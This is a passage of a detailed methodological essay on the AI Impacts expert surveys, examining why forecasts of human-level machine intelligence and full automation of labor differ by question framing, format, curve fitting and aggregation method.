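Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

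What anchoring predicts for the survey depends on which number was the anchor. If respondents anchored on the date they had just given for an occupation they expected to be automated late, their dates for full automation of labor should be about 100 years away, and they were. But this is weak evidence of bias, because careful reasoning would produce similar answers. Someone who believes that novelists' work won't be automated for 100 years should say at least 100 years for all occupations.

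Anchoring also can't explain the 100-year median. The medians for the items before it were 10, 30, 13.5 and 50 years, all of which would have pulled it down. Nor can anchoring explain the median for AI researcher, which followed three much earlier dates and was still later than the one for HLMI. Respondents may instead have been contrasting each item with the earlier ones. If they had given surgeons 30 years and thought AI research was much harder than surgery, they had to answer well above 30 to show the difference. Respondents who dated HLMI with no other items on the page had no such comparison to make.

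People judge a possibility more probable when someone spells out what it includes, an effect known as unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked participants about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average probability of 58%. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

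Asking respondents to name an occupation that will be hard to automate should lower the probability they give to full automation of labor by any given year, and so make its date later. Spelling out the different ways an event can happen tends to make it seem more likely, as when death from natural causes is broken down into heart disease, cancer and other causes, any one of which is enough. But full automation requires every occupation to be automated, and a single job that resists automation is enough to prevent it. Listing occupations such as truck driver and surgeon therefore draws attention to the ways full automation might not have happened yet. It would predict an earlier date only if automating any one of them were enough.

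Research on events with many requirements supports the same prediction. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper reports an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷) and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people start from the 90% and don't reduce it enough to account for the number of draws.

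Applied to the survey, this suggests that the task group dated HLMI too early because it thought of how soon machines would manage a typical hard task and didn't allow enough for the number of tasks they would all have to manage. The occupation group was considering an obstacle to automation, which made its dates for full automation of labor later. Both effects widen the gap.

Familiarity may add to this. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in 2017 that AI researchers gave their own job such a late date because they deal with its difficulties every day, while they picture writing a bestseller only vaguely. The 2016 aggregate forecasts put a machine-written bestseller at 2049 and an automated AI researcher several decades later. The 2023 list of late occupations also fits his suggestion, since its largest category includes the respondents' own work. But the researchers may also have been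 right about their jobs, since people who build automation might reasonably expect to be needed until everything else is automated.

People sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error that Tversky and Kahneman named the **conjunction fallacy** in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, at a conference in 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, but the second group's estimate was about three times as high, apparently because the invasion gave a plausible reason for the suspension.

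The fallacy fits the reversal at the bottom of the table, where the date for all occupations together was earlier than the date for one of them. But it makes full automation of labor look more probable, and so earlier, which would narrow the gap. It helps explain the gap only on the HLMI side, where the task group's date for HLMI, which should include the automation of AI research, was earlier than the occupation group's date for that single job. As in the experiment with the forecasters, no individual saw both questions.

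Of these effects, unpacking most clearly predicts a later date, and it explains why the late occupation and full automation of labor have almost the same date. It explains the date for AI researcher less well, because that date was already late before respondents named an obstacle. A narrow reading of "task" easily explains that date. The two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the published answers better than any of the others.

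Evidence is mixed on how much a list of examples can change experts' answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which the public's estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of improbable events. Grace and colleagues think that AI experts may be less susceptible because of their knowledge and quantitative training. In their own 2023 survey, they asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and adding an example about biased AI systems for half of the respondents made no difference. That question was about priorities and already had four examples, so the result is a poor guide to how examples affect people asked to name the last job to be automated.

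### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Repeating the same survey can't separate causes that always occur together. The following changes to it could.

| Change to the survey | Explanation tested | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Put the list of occupations before the HLMI question | Order | HLMI moves later |
| Ask about full automation of labor without the list | Order | Full automation of labor moves earlier |
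| State that "every task" includes open-ended duties and manual work | Narrow or purely mental reading of "task" | HLMI moves later |
| Ask separately when machines could do every job and when they will be doing it | Adoption | The "could" date moves close to HLMI |
| Give both groups the clause about disruption | Disruption | Full automation of labor moves earlier |
| Ask about all occupations except managers and political leaders | Resistance to takeover | The date moves much earlier |

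The first two changes work best together. A team could randomly assign respondents to four groups and ask each group about either tasks or occupations, with or without the list. If the list causes the gap, the two groups that see it will give later dates, whichever event they forecast. If the wording causes it, the later dates will come from the two groups asked about occupations, whether or not they see the list. A sample the size of the 2023 survey's could support this comparison.

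Asking each respondent both questions would test whether respondents regard the two events as different. Those who notice the connection may bring their dates together. Those who still give dates decades apart could be asked to name an occupation that machines still could not do when they did every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answers would show whether they were thinking of unwritten duties, manual skill or customers who want a human. But people like to appear consistent and may align their dates for that reason alone, so the team would need to vary which question came first and compare each person's first answer with the answers of people who saw only one question.

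No published edition of the survey includes these experiments, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical so that it can measure changes in opinion over time.

A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh comes closest to asking about occupations before HLMI. Walsh asked experts in AI and robotics which of a long list of occupations were at risk of automation, and when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues call his HLMI question almost identical to theirs. They report median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI of 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists, compared with 2057 in their own survey. If respondents considered the jobs first, and thinking about jobs were enough to delay a forecast by half a century, Walsh's dates should have been much later. But this is a weak test of unpacking, because the experts only had to classify the occupations, not estimate when each would be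 automated or name one of the last to go.

For their 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted respondents from 2016 and matched the answers of 49 of them across the two surveys (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They were studying how forecasts change over time, so they didn't use the matched answers to compare the questions about tasks and occupations. Researchers could make that comparison by recontacting each group and asking the question it wasn't asked in 2016.

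Another test might not need a new survey. In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for four of the 39 example tasks, chosen at random. If examples shape what people take "every task" to mean, respondents given hard tasks, such as proving publishable theorems, should give later HLMI dates than those given easy ones, such as playing Angry Birds. This test works only where the tasks came before the HLMI question. In the 2016 order they came after it, so the 2016 answers could serve as a control, since task difficulty should not affect their HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymized data from the later surveys online.

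## How curve fitting and averaging affect the gap

Half of the occupation group in the 2016 survey answered in the fixed-years format, so they never named a 50% date. AI Impacts reports that their median answers for 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 0.01% and 3%. To get a 50% date from answers like these, Grace and colleagues had to extend each fitted curve far past 50 years.

The other half named a date, and their raw median was 90 years, 32 years earlier than the aggregate date of 122 years. Part of the difference comes from the low probabilities that the fixed-years respondents gave, and part comes from the curve fitting and averaging.

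### A 50% date from a 3% answer

Suppose one respondent gave all three of these median answers. A gamma curve whose shape k is a whole number describes the wait for k consecutive steps, each taking a random time that averages θ years (the curve's scale). With k = 1, there is a single step, and its chance of happening in the coming year never changes. With k = 6, all six steps have to finish, so an early date is very unlikely, but the probability climbs quickly later.

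When k = 1, the probability by year t is 1 − e^(−t/θ). Setting this to 3% at 50 years gives θ = −50/ln(0.97), or about 1,642 years. The curve reaches 50% at θ · ln 2, which is 1,138 years. The table compares this curve with two other gamma curves that pass through the same 3% point.

| Curve | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 6 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 3% | 123 |
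| k = 2 | 0.14% | 0.53% | 3% | 314 |
| k = 1 | 0.61% | 1.21% | 3% | 1,138 |
| Median answers | 0% | 0.01% | 3% | Not asked |

At the years in the question, the three curves are never more than 1.2 percentage points apart. Their 50% dates are a thousand years apart. (The 123 in the first row is close to the survey's 122 by coincidence. It belongs to one invented respondent and an arbitrary choice of k, while the survey's figure is an average over both formats.)

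The survey's least-squares fit would give this respondent a curve with a k of about 8.4, which reaches 50% after about 105 years. If the respondent had answered 1% instead of 0.01% for 20 years and left the other answers alone, the best-fitting curve would reach 50% after roughly 500 years. Raising the early probability delays the 50% date because a curve that is already at 1% by year 20 and only at 3% by year 50 must be climbing slowly. Few people filling in a twelve-minute survey can confidently tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance.

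Extrapolation also adds uncertainty to the date from the task question, but far less than to the date for full automation of labor. The median answer for the longest period was 30% within 40 years, so the curve has to be extended only from 30% to 50%. Gamma curves through that point with k = 6, 2 and 1 reach 50% after 50, 61 and 78 years. The task answers also distinguish between the curves better than the labor answers do. At year 20, the median answer was 10%, and the three curves give about 3%, 11% and 16%.

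Grace and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals in the 2018 paper by drawing new samples from their respondents 10,000 times and recomputing the average curve each time. The intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on who happened to reply, but not how much it depends on the choice of gamma curves, because every recomputation uses them.

### Answers of zero and "never"

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent the beliefs of a respondent who thinks that some occupation will never be automatable, or who gives full automation of labor a 40% chance of ever happening.

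Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's questionnaire for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* offered a box marked "never". The later surveys had only a field for a number of years, and some people typed "never" or "infinity" into it. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data, and with the longest time any other respondent had given in the 2022 data. They found that the exact size of the 2023 replacement made no difference, as one would expect, since a date either a million or a hundred million years away adds nothing to the average probability in 2116.

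Few people in the fixed-probabilities format answered "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) includes the raw 2023 answers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of full automation of labor was about a million years. If nearly all of that comes from the number substituted for "never", about one respondent in a hundred gave that answer. By the same reasoning, about one in two hundred did for HLMI.

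In the fixed-years format, people with this view would have typed 0% three times. At least 15% of the 2023 respondents in that format gave full automation of labor no chance within 50 years. Some may have meant "never" and others "not this century", but their answers are identical. Any curve that stays close to zero for 50 years matches three zeros almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% after 300 years or 30,000, so the estimated date depends on details of the fitting software.

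Respondents whose probabilities stay at zero indefinitely still affect the average. If they make up a fifth of the sample, the average reaches 50% only when everyone else averages 62.5%. A headline date can therefore be late because most respondents expect the event to happen late, or because a minority expects it never to happen.

### Averaging and the tails

Averaging people's years instead of their probabilities is useless because a handful of enormous answers dominate the mean. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

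Averaging probabilities avoids that absurdity, since nobody's probability can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. It still produces a wide forecast when people disagree. For any set of forecasts with equal weight and finite variances,

variance of the averaged forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The last term is disagreement. If one person is sure of 2050 and another is sure of 2150, the average of their forecasts looks like the forecast of a single very uncertain person. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, adds that the averaged curve can have fat tails and several peaks even when every individual forecast is a normal distribution.

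*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if the spread of each forecaster's predictions matches how often they are wrong, the average of their forecasts is, under mild conditions, too spread out. One remedy is to average quantiles, meaning the years at which each person's curve reaches a given probability. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this leaves the mean of the combined forecast unchanged and reduces its variance.

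A narrower forecast is an improvement only if the wider one was too wide. People are often overconfident, and the extra spread from averaging probabilities then corrects for this. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* tested quantile averaging on data from 49 studies of expert judgment and found that it gave more informative but less accurate forecasts. In 28 of the studies, a standard statistical test would have rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes the evidence on the two methods as mixed.

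The AI survey data included answers of a hundred million years, so averaging quantiles was not practical. Adamczewski instead took the median of the probabilities given by respondents' curves at each future year, because extreme answers have little effect on it. Another convenience is that taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions.

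### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers

Adamczewski wrote new code for the 2023 survey and varied the steps between the raw answers and the headline date.

| Step | Original analysis | Adamczewski's version | Effect on the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for each respondent | Gamma | A flexible curve that passes through all three answers | Minimal |
| Measure of fitting error | Squared difference in probability | Log loss, tested on gamma and other standard curves | Hardly any |
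| Combining respondents | Mean probability | Median probability | Large |
| Task and occupation questions | Reported separately | Pooled with equal weight | Large |

Log loss heavily penalises a curve that turns a 90% answer into near certainty, while squared error barely penalises it. The flexible curves have no fitting error, so they made the choice between the two measures unnecessary. Adamczewski pooled the two questions by combining their answers into one set before taking the median, and resampled the smaller occupation group so that it counted as much as the task group. This leaves open whether the two questions should be pooled.

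The resulting dates are as follows.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves and mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, gamma curves and mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for full automation of labor is 2110 here and 2116 in the published paper. Adamczewski quotes both without explaining the difference, which is small compared with everything else in the table.

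With the original method, the task–occupation gap is 20 years at the 20% level, 63 years at 50% and 733 years at 80%. No single number describes the gap, and there is no special reason to prefer the commonly quoted 50% level. The year 2843 is also a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed, since the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format thought full automation would be 90% likely within 100 years.

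Polarised opinion explains the late date. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with curves near zero and another with curves near 100%. By 2500 most curves were close to 100%, but a substantial minority were still far lower. An average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves are still near zero, but a median isn't affected by how low those curves are. Opinion on HLMI was skewed in the same way, but never divided as sharply into two groups.

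The pooled row confirms that the choice of median caused much of the change in the upper tail. If Adamczewski had pooled the questions and kept the mean, the pooled curve would have run between the two separate curves, with an 80% date between 2110 and 2843. With the median, the 80% date was 2103, earlier than either. Median aggregation made the forecast more concentrated for every milestone Adamczewski plotted, with later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones.

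But near 50% the mean and the median nearly agree. When Adamczewski applied the median and the flexible curves to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published 2047 and 2116. This makes sense if respondents are polarised, with most curves near either zero or 100%. The mean then passes 50% at about the time that half of the curves have moved from near zero to near 100%, and so does the median. So the gap of about 70 years in 2023 doesn't depend on using the mean. Pooling gives a single date, 2073, only because it merges the two groups of answers.

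Adamczewski expressed "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement and described the mean as a reasonable option. Another candidate, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It distinguishes sharply between a 1% and a 0.1% forecast, while both count as roughly zero in the ordinary mean. It failed here because many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in almost any given year, and one such curve pulls the whole aggregate to that extreme.

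### Why the choice of curve hardly mattered

Changing the curve family had a minimal effect when Adamczewski fitted each family to all three of a respondent's answers. The three gamma curves in the worked example gave dates a thousand years apart, but they had only the 3% point in common and missed the 20-year answer by up to 1.2 points. They show how much a small imprecision in a respondent's answers can matter, not that analysts who start from identical answers will disagree.

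Half of the respondents also left little to extrapolate, because the fixed-probabilities format asked them for their 50% date directly. Gamma curves fit some of their answers badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But in the worst fits that Adamczewski examined in this format, the curve always missed the 10% or 90% answer, not the 50% answer.

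Averaging limits the effect of the other half. In the worked example, the curves with k = 2 and k = 1 reach 50% probability more than 800 years apart, but at year 122 they are at 14% and 7%. Switching one person in a group of 97 from one curve to the other would move the aggregate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A shift in the same direction for everyone would move the aggregate. At year 122 the k = 6 curve stands at 49%, so if the whole fixed-years half looked like the example and moved from k = 6 to k = 1, the aggregate would drop by about 21 points. Adamczewski tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves as well as the flexible ones, and no variation had a dramatic effect. The gamma fits showed some systematic errors, though, and Adamczewski says it is not fully clear why these had so little influence on the aggregate.

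Several smooth curves can agree on an extrapolation that is wrong. In 2023 the fixed-years respondents gave full automation of labor an average probability of 24.7% within 50 years, and their answers don't cover later years. If their average had jumped to 100% in year 51, the aggregate of the two equal halves would have passed 50% that year. If it had stayed at 24.7%, the aggregate would not have reached 50% until the fixed-probabilities half averaged about 75%. Neither extreme is plausible, but both are consistent with the answers, so the date in between depends on the assumption of a smooth curve.

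The 2016 date is based on weaker data than the 2023 date. The median answer for 50 years was 3% in 2016 and 10% in 2023, and only about an eighth as many people answered the question in 2016. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 survey, so the reassuring result about curve families may not fully apply to 2016.

### The gap before any curve is fitted

The gap appears in the 2016 raw medians, before any curve fitting or averaging. The median time to a 50% chance was 40 years under one framing and 90 under the other, and the median chance within 20 years was 10% versus 0.01%. The raw answers from the much larger 2023 survey show the same pattern.

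| Raw answers in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Mean chance within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Mean chance within the longest period asked about | 54.6% (40 years) | 24.7% (50 years) |

The means in the lower half of the table are useful because they average respondents' probabilities, as the aggregate forecast does, but only at years that respondents considered. On average, the task group gave its event nearly three times the probability of happening within 20 years that the occupation group gave its own. The task group's mean also passed 50% within the period the survey asked about, so finding its 50% date required no extrapolation.

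The median 50% answers are 50 years apart in both surveys. Curve fitting and averaging did not create this gap, but they affect its size, which can be 50 years, 77 years or, at the 80% level in 2023, more than 700 years.

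## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

In the survey, people who gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format) expected the same AI milestones later than people who gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format). This difference is called the format gap.

The simplest evidence for the framing effect needs no curve fitting. In 2016, people asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median of 40 years, while people asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the format made no difference, the second median should have been about 50%, because half of the first group thought HLMI would be at least 50% likely within 40 years.

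This comparison was possible only because a typo changed the last year in the fixed-years question about HLMI from 50 to 40. The median answers in the other format were 15, 40 and 100 years, so a probability for year 50 would have matched none of them. The 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) still has the typo, which Grace and colleagues say they kept so that the editions would stay comparable.

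The questionnaires and the project page list 20 as the middle year, so the 25 in the appendix to the 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues is probably a mistake. If 25 were right, the format gap would be at least as large as it looks, because people who gave 10% for year 25 would have given 10% or less for year 20.

The same check works for the occupation questions. The table shows every year for which the 2016 medians in both formats can be compared directly.

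| Event | Years from 2016 | Chance, fixed-probabilities format | Chance, fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |
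| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

AI Impacts wrote that the fixed-years format "universally" produced later timelines for these events. That is correct except for a tie on truck drivers at 10 years. The formats differed most, by 40 percentage points each, on surgeons and on AI researchers, the respondents' own job. Half of those who named years thought there was at least a 50% chance that AI researchers would be automatable within 50 years, while the median probability in the fixed-years format was 10%. Only about fifty people answered the occupation questions in each format, so the differences for individual occupations are imprecise.

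### The regression in the 2018 paper

Grace and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the format gap for HLMI. They took the 50% date from each respondent's fitted curve and predicted its logarithm from the question format and the respondent's gender, citation count, seniority and region of undergraduate study. Because they had assigned the formats at random, including the other variables mainly reduces noise.

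The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34, with a standard error of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.044. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means multiplying the number of years by e^(−0.34), or about 0.71. People who were asked for years therefore gave dates about 29% closer than people who were asked for probabilities. Someone whose answers in the fixed-years format implied a wait of 50 years would be expected to say about 36 years in the fixed-probabilities format.

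This percentage assumes that the format variable was a plain yes or no. The team wrote that they "standardized inputs" but didn't specify which ones. If they rescaled the format variable by its standard deviation, as researchers often do with citation counts, switching formats would move it by about two units, and the reduction would be about 49%. The row's label in the results names the fixed-probabilities format as a category, which suggests that they did not rescale it.

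The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 49% fewer years under the fixed-probabilities format, and its p-value of 0.044 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. On its own, the regression would be weak evidence for a format gap. In the same regression, region mattered more than format. Having studied in North America instead of Asia multiplies the expected wait by almost three (a coefficient of 1.05), while switching from the fixed-probabilities to the fixed-years format multiplies it by 1.4.

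### The 32 narrow tasks

The 2018 paper reports that the format affected answers to all of the survey's prediction questions. The 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, are the best test because they cover many different events. Each respondent answered about the timing of four randomly chosen tasks, all in the same format. Between 24 and 52 people answered about each task, so the median for a task in one format typically comes from fewer than twenty answers.

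AI Impacts published the medians for every task in both formats. The two sets can be compared directly for the twenty-five tasks where they have at least one year in common. For example, people who named years thought machines would have a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within 50 years, while people who named probabilities put the chance at 40%.

The remaining seven have a probability in common. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format thought a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 90% likely within 5.5 years. In the fixed-years format, the median reached 90% only at 20 years.

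A third kind of comparison uses the fact that a cumulative probability can't fall over time. If people who named years gave a task a 90% chance within 15 years, they must also give it at least 90% within 20. If the median answer from people asked for probabilities is 60% for year 20, their forecast is later, even though nobody in the first group named year 20. The table adds these comparisons one at a time.

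| Points compared | Fixed-years later | Fixed-years earlier | Tied | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year (25 tasks) | 18 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Same year or same probability (32 tasks) | 27 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Also using the rule that probabilities can't fall (32 tasks) | 28 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the format made no difference, the tasks should have split about evenly between the two directions. The tasks aren't fully independent, since each person answered four of them, but a split of 28 to 2 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

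The two exceptions are translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual text, like the Rosetta stone, and transcribing accented speech in a noisy room. For transcription, people who named years gave a 50% chance within 10 years and 90% within 20, while people who named probabilities gave 65% and 95%. For the Rosetta stone task, both groups gave a 50% chance within 20 years, but people who named probabilities were more optimistic at both 10 and 50 years.

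Language probably doesn't explain the two exceptions. Both involve it, but three other language tasks (ordinary translation, learning to translate speech from subtitled films, and reading text aloud like a voice actor) followed the usual pattern. About 35 people answered about each exception, so a few unusual respondents could have reversed the order.

The two mixed cases are assembling any LEGO set and producing a song that could pass for one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. For both, the fixed-years answers were more optimistic about the first 10 years and less optimistic about the first 20.

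The format gap appeared for "most of the tasks and occupations", as AI Impacts put it in its summary, but not for every question.

### Later answers or more spread-out answers

The fixed-years format might shift a forecast, moving every date later by a similar amount. Or it might spread the forecast out, moving the early dates earlier and the late dates later while the middle stays where it was. AI Impacts (2017) describes the fixed-years curves as both later and "consistently a little flatter", which suggests some of each.

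The narrow tasks make it possible to compare the middle of the curve with the late end. The table includes every case where the two formats share a year, grouped by the chance that people in the fixed-probabilities format gave for that year.

| Chance in the fixed-probabilities format | Cases | Average chance in the fixed-years format | Lower / equal / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% | 2 / 0 / 1 |
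| 50% | 17 | 43% | 8 / 6 / 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 63% | 14 / 0 / 2 |

The two formats nearly agree at 50% but differ widely at 90%. If one format simply shifted the probability curve a few years later, the gap in probability would be largest where the curve is steepest, usually near the middle, and very small near the top, where the curve has flattened.

This is especially clear for fifteen of the tasks, because people in the fixed-probabilities format gave them nearly the same forecast, with medians of 10 years for a 50% chance and between 15 and 20 years for a 90% chance. In the fixed-years format, the medians for these tasks averaged 42% within 10 years, 67% within 20 and 92% within 50. Interpolating between these averages gives a 50% chance at about 13 years, a few years later than in the fixed-probabilities format, and a 90% chance at about 45 years, more than twice as long.

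The early end is harder to measure because most of these tasks had already reached 10% within five years in the fixed-probabilities format, and the earliest date in the fixed-years format was 10 years. More distant events are more informative. Their 10% dates were later in the fixed-years format, moving from 15 to 20 years for HLMI and from 25 to 50 years for AI researcher. If the format had only spread forecasts out, these events would have looked more likely in the early years. Respondents also gave surgeons, theorem proving and bestselling novels lower probabilities within 10 years in the fixed-years format.

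For distant events, then, the format moved the early dates later as well. The change is better described as a stretch, which multiplies the number of years until each date by the same factor greater than one, than as a shift or a spread. A stretch makes the whole forecast later and also wider, because distant dates move by more years than near ones.

The 2023 medians for HLMI fit a stretch almost perfectly, since the times to a 10% and a 50% chance were both twice as long in the fixed-years format as in the fixed-probabilities format. Adamczewski lists 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance with fixed probabilities. With fixed years, the medians reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

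But the stretch was not the same for everyone. Adamczewski also gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of answers to each question, so we can compare optimists and pessimists across the two formats. In the next table, an "early" forecast is one where only about 15% of respondents gave a forecast at least as early, and a "late" forecast is one where about 85% did.

| Event and forecast | Years from 2023 | Chance, fixed-probabilities format | Chance, fixed-years format |
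|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, early | 10 | Between 50% and 90% | 50% |
| HLMI, early | 20 | At least 90% | 75% |
| HLMI, median | 20 | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI, late | 20 | 10% | 4% |
| Full automation of labor, early | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Full automation of labor, early | 20 | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labor, early | 50 | At least 90% | 60% |

The early forecasts for full automation of labor agree at 10 years and differ after that. The early forecasts for HLMI already differ by then, because people who named years reached 50% at 7 years and people who named probabilities reached it at 10. The difference is larger for a 90% chance, which moved from 15 years to between 20 and 40. The narrow tasks, which most respondents also expected soon, show a similar pattern. Overall, the fixed-years format reliably makes people less sure that an event will have happened by a distant date. It also lowers their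 probabilities for the near future, though less consistently when they think the event is close.

### Online workers and later editions

The format gap also appeared among people outside AI research. Before the 2016 survey, the team tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. According to AI Impacts, these workers also gave later forecasts in the fixed-years format for most of the events. AI Impacts didn't publish the numbers, so the tests support the direction of the effect but not its size. In 2017 it called the evidence for the effect "modest".

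The later editions made the evidence much stronger. The table gives the number of years until the aggregate forecast for HLMI reaches 50%.

| Survey | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format | Both formats combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 46 | 37 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 | 24 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a preliminary report written just after the survey closed, gives the 2022 figures for the separate formats. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the combined figure, 36.6 years before rounding. The paper on the 2016 survey graphs the two curves but doesn't state their 50% dates, and the 2024 results still appear to be unpublished.

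The gap between the two framings was 17 years in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.0 because the forecasts became shorter. The 2023 survey was large enough that chance can't plausibly explain a twofold difference.

The wait for HLMI also fell by 12 years in each format between the two surveys, so researchers' expectations did change. Comparing answers across formats could hide that change. If one team had asked for years in 2022 and another for probabilities in 2023, the forecast would have risen from 29 years to 34, and experts would have seemed to grow more sceptical.

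The question format matters for comparisons with older surveys, which usually asked for years. When AI Impacts compared its 2016 results with those surveys, it used only the answers from its fixed-probabilities format.

The gap also appears in the 2023 answers about particular jobs, such as Adamczewski's example of retail sales. Among people asked for a year, about 85% thought that by 2043 machines would have at least an even chance of being able to do a salesperson's job. Among people asked for the probability by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so only about half thought so. For 2073, the median probability was 90%. Among people asked for a year, even the 85th-percentile answer for a 90% chance was much earlier than 2073.

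### The format gap and the task–occupation gap

Question format has the smaller of the survey's two large framing effects. In 2023, changing the format moved the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years. The format change doubled the time until that date, and asking about occupations nearly quadrupled it. In 2022, the format moved the date by 17 years and asking about occupations moved it by 104.

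One gap can't explain the other, because the team used both formats for both events, and the task–occupation gap appears within each format. The 2023 medians for the chance of each event within 20 years show this:

| Event | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | At most 10% | 2% |

(The "at most 10%" comes from a median of 40 years for a 10% chance.)

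The two effects add up. Someone could cite the 50% in the top left corner to report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people soon, or the 2% in the bottom right to report the opposite. Both numbers come from the same survey, and only random assignment determined which respondents contributed to each.

The headline results show only one of the two effects. The organisers publish separate dates for tasks and occupations, but each date combines the two question formats with equal weight. The 2023 survey's HLMI date of 2047 therefore lies between 2040, for people asked for years, and 2057, for people asked for probabilities. Adamczewski points out that this is inconsistent. If sensitivity to framing is a reason to separate the task and occupation forecasts, it is also a reason to separate the formats, which would give the survey four headline dates instead of two.

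## Why the question format changes the answer, and which format is more accurate

Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were much less sure that an event would have happened by a distant date than respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. They also gave lower probabilities for the early years when they thought an event was far off. Psychologists know several reasons why equivalent questions get different answers, but most explain only one of these two differences.

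Grace and colleagues wrote that earlier forecasting research had documented differences between the formats. They cited a 2013 conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and a 2016 article by Wallsten and others, but did not say which format had produced later or wider forecasts. In December 2017, AI Impacts wrote that it had not seen this bias elsewhere. Both statements can be true if the earlier studies found some other difference, such as how spread out the answers were.

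### Ranges that people produce are too narrow

People are extremely overconfident when they produce their own ranges, but fairly realistic when they judge the probability of a statement someone else has supplied. Often only about 40% of the true values fall inside ranges that people call 100% certain. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) introduce this well-known difference in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* with the example of a customer who wants a banker's view of next year's interest rate. The customer can ask for a range that will contain the rate with 90% probability, or name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall inside it.

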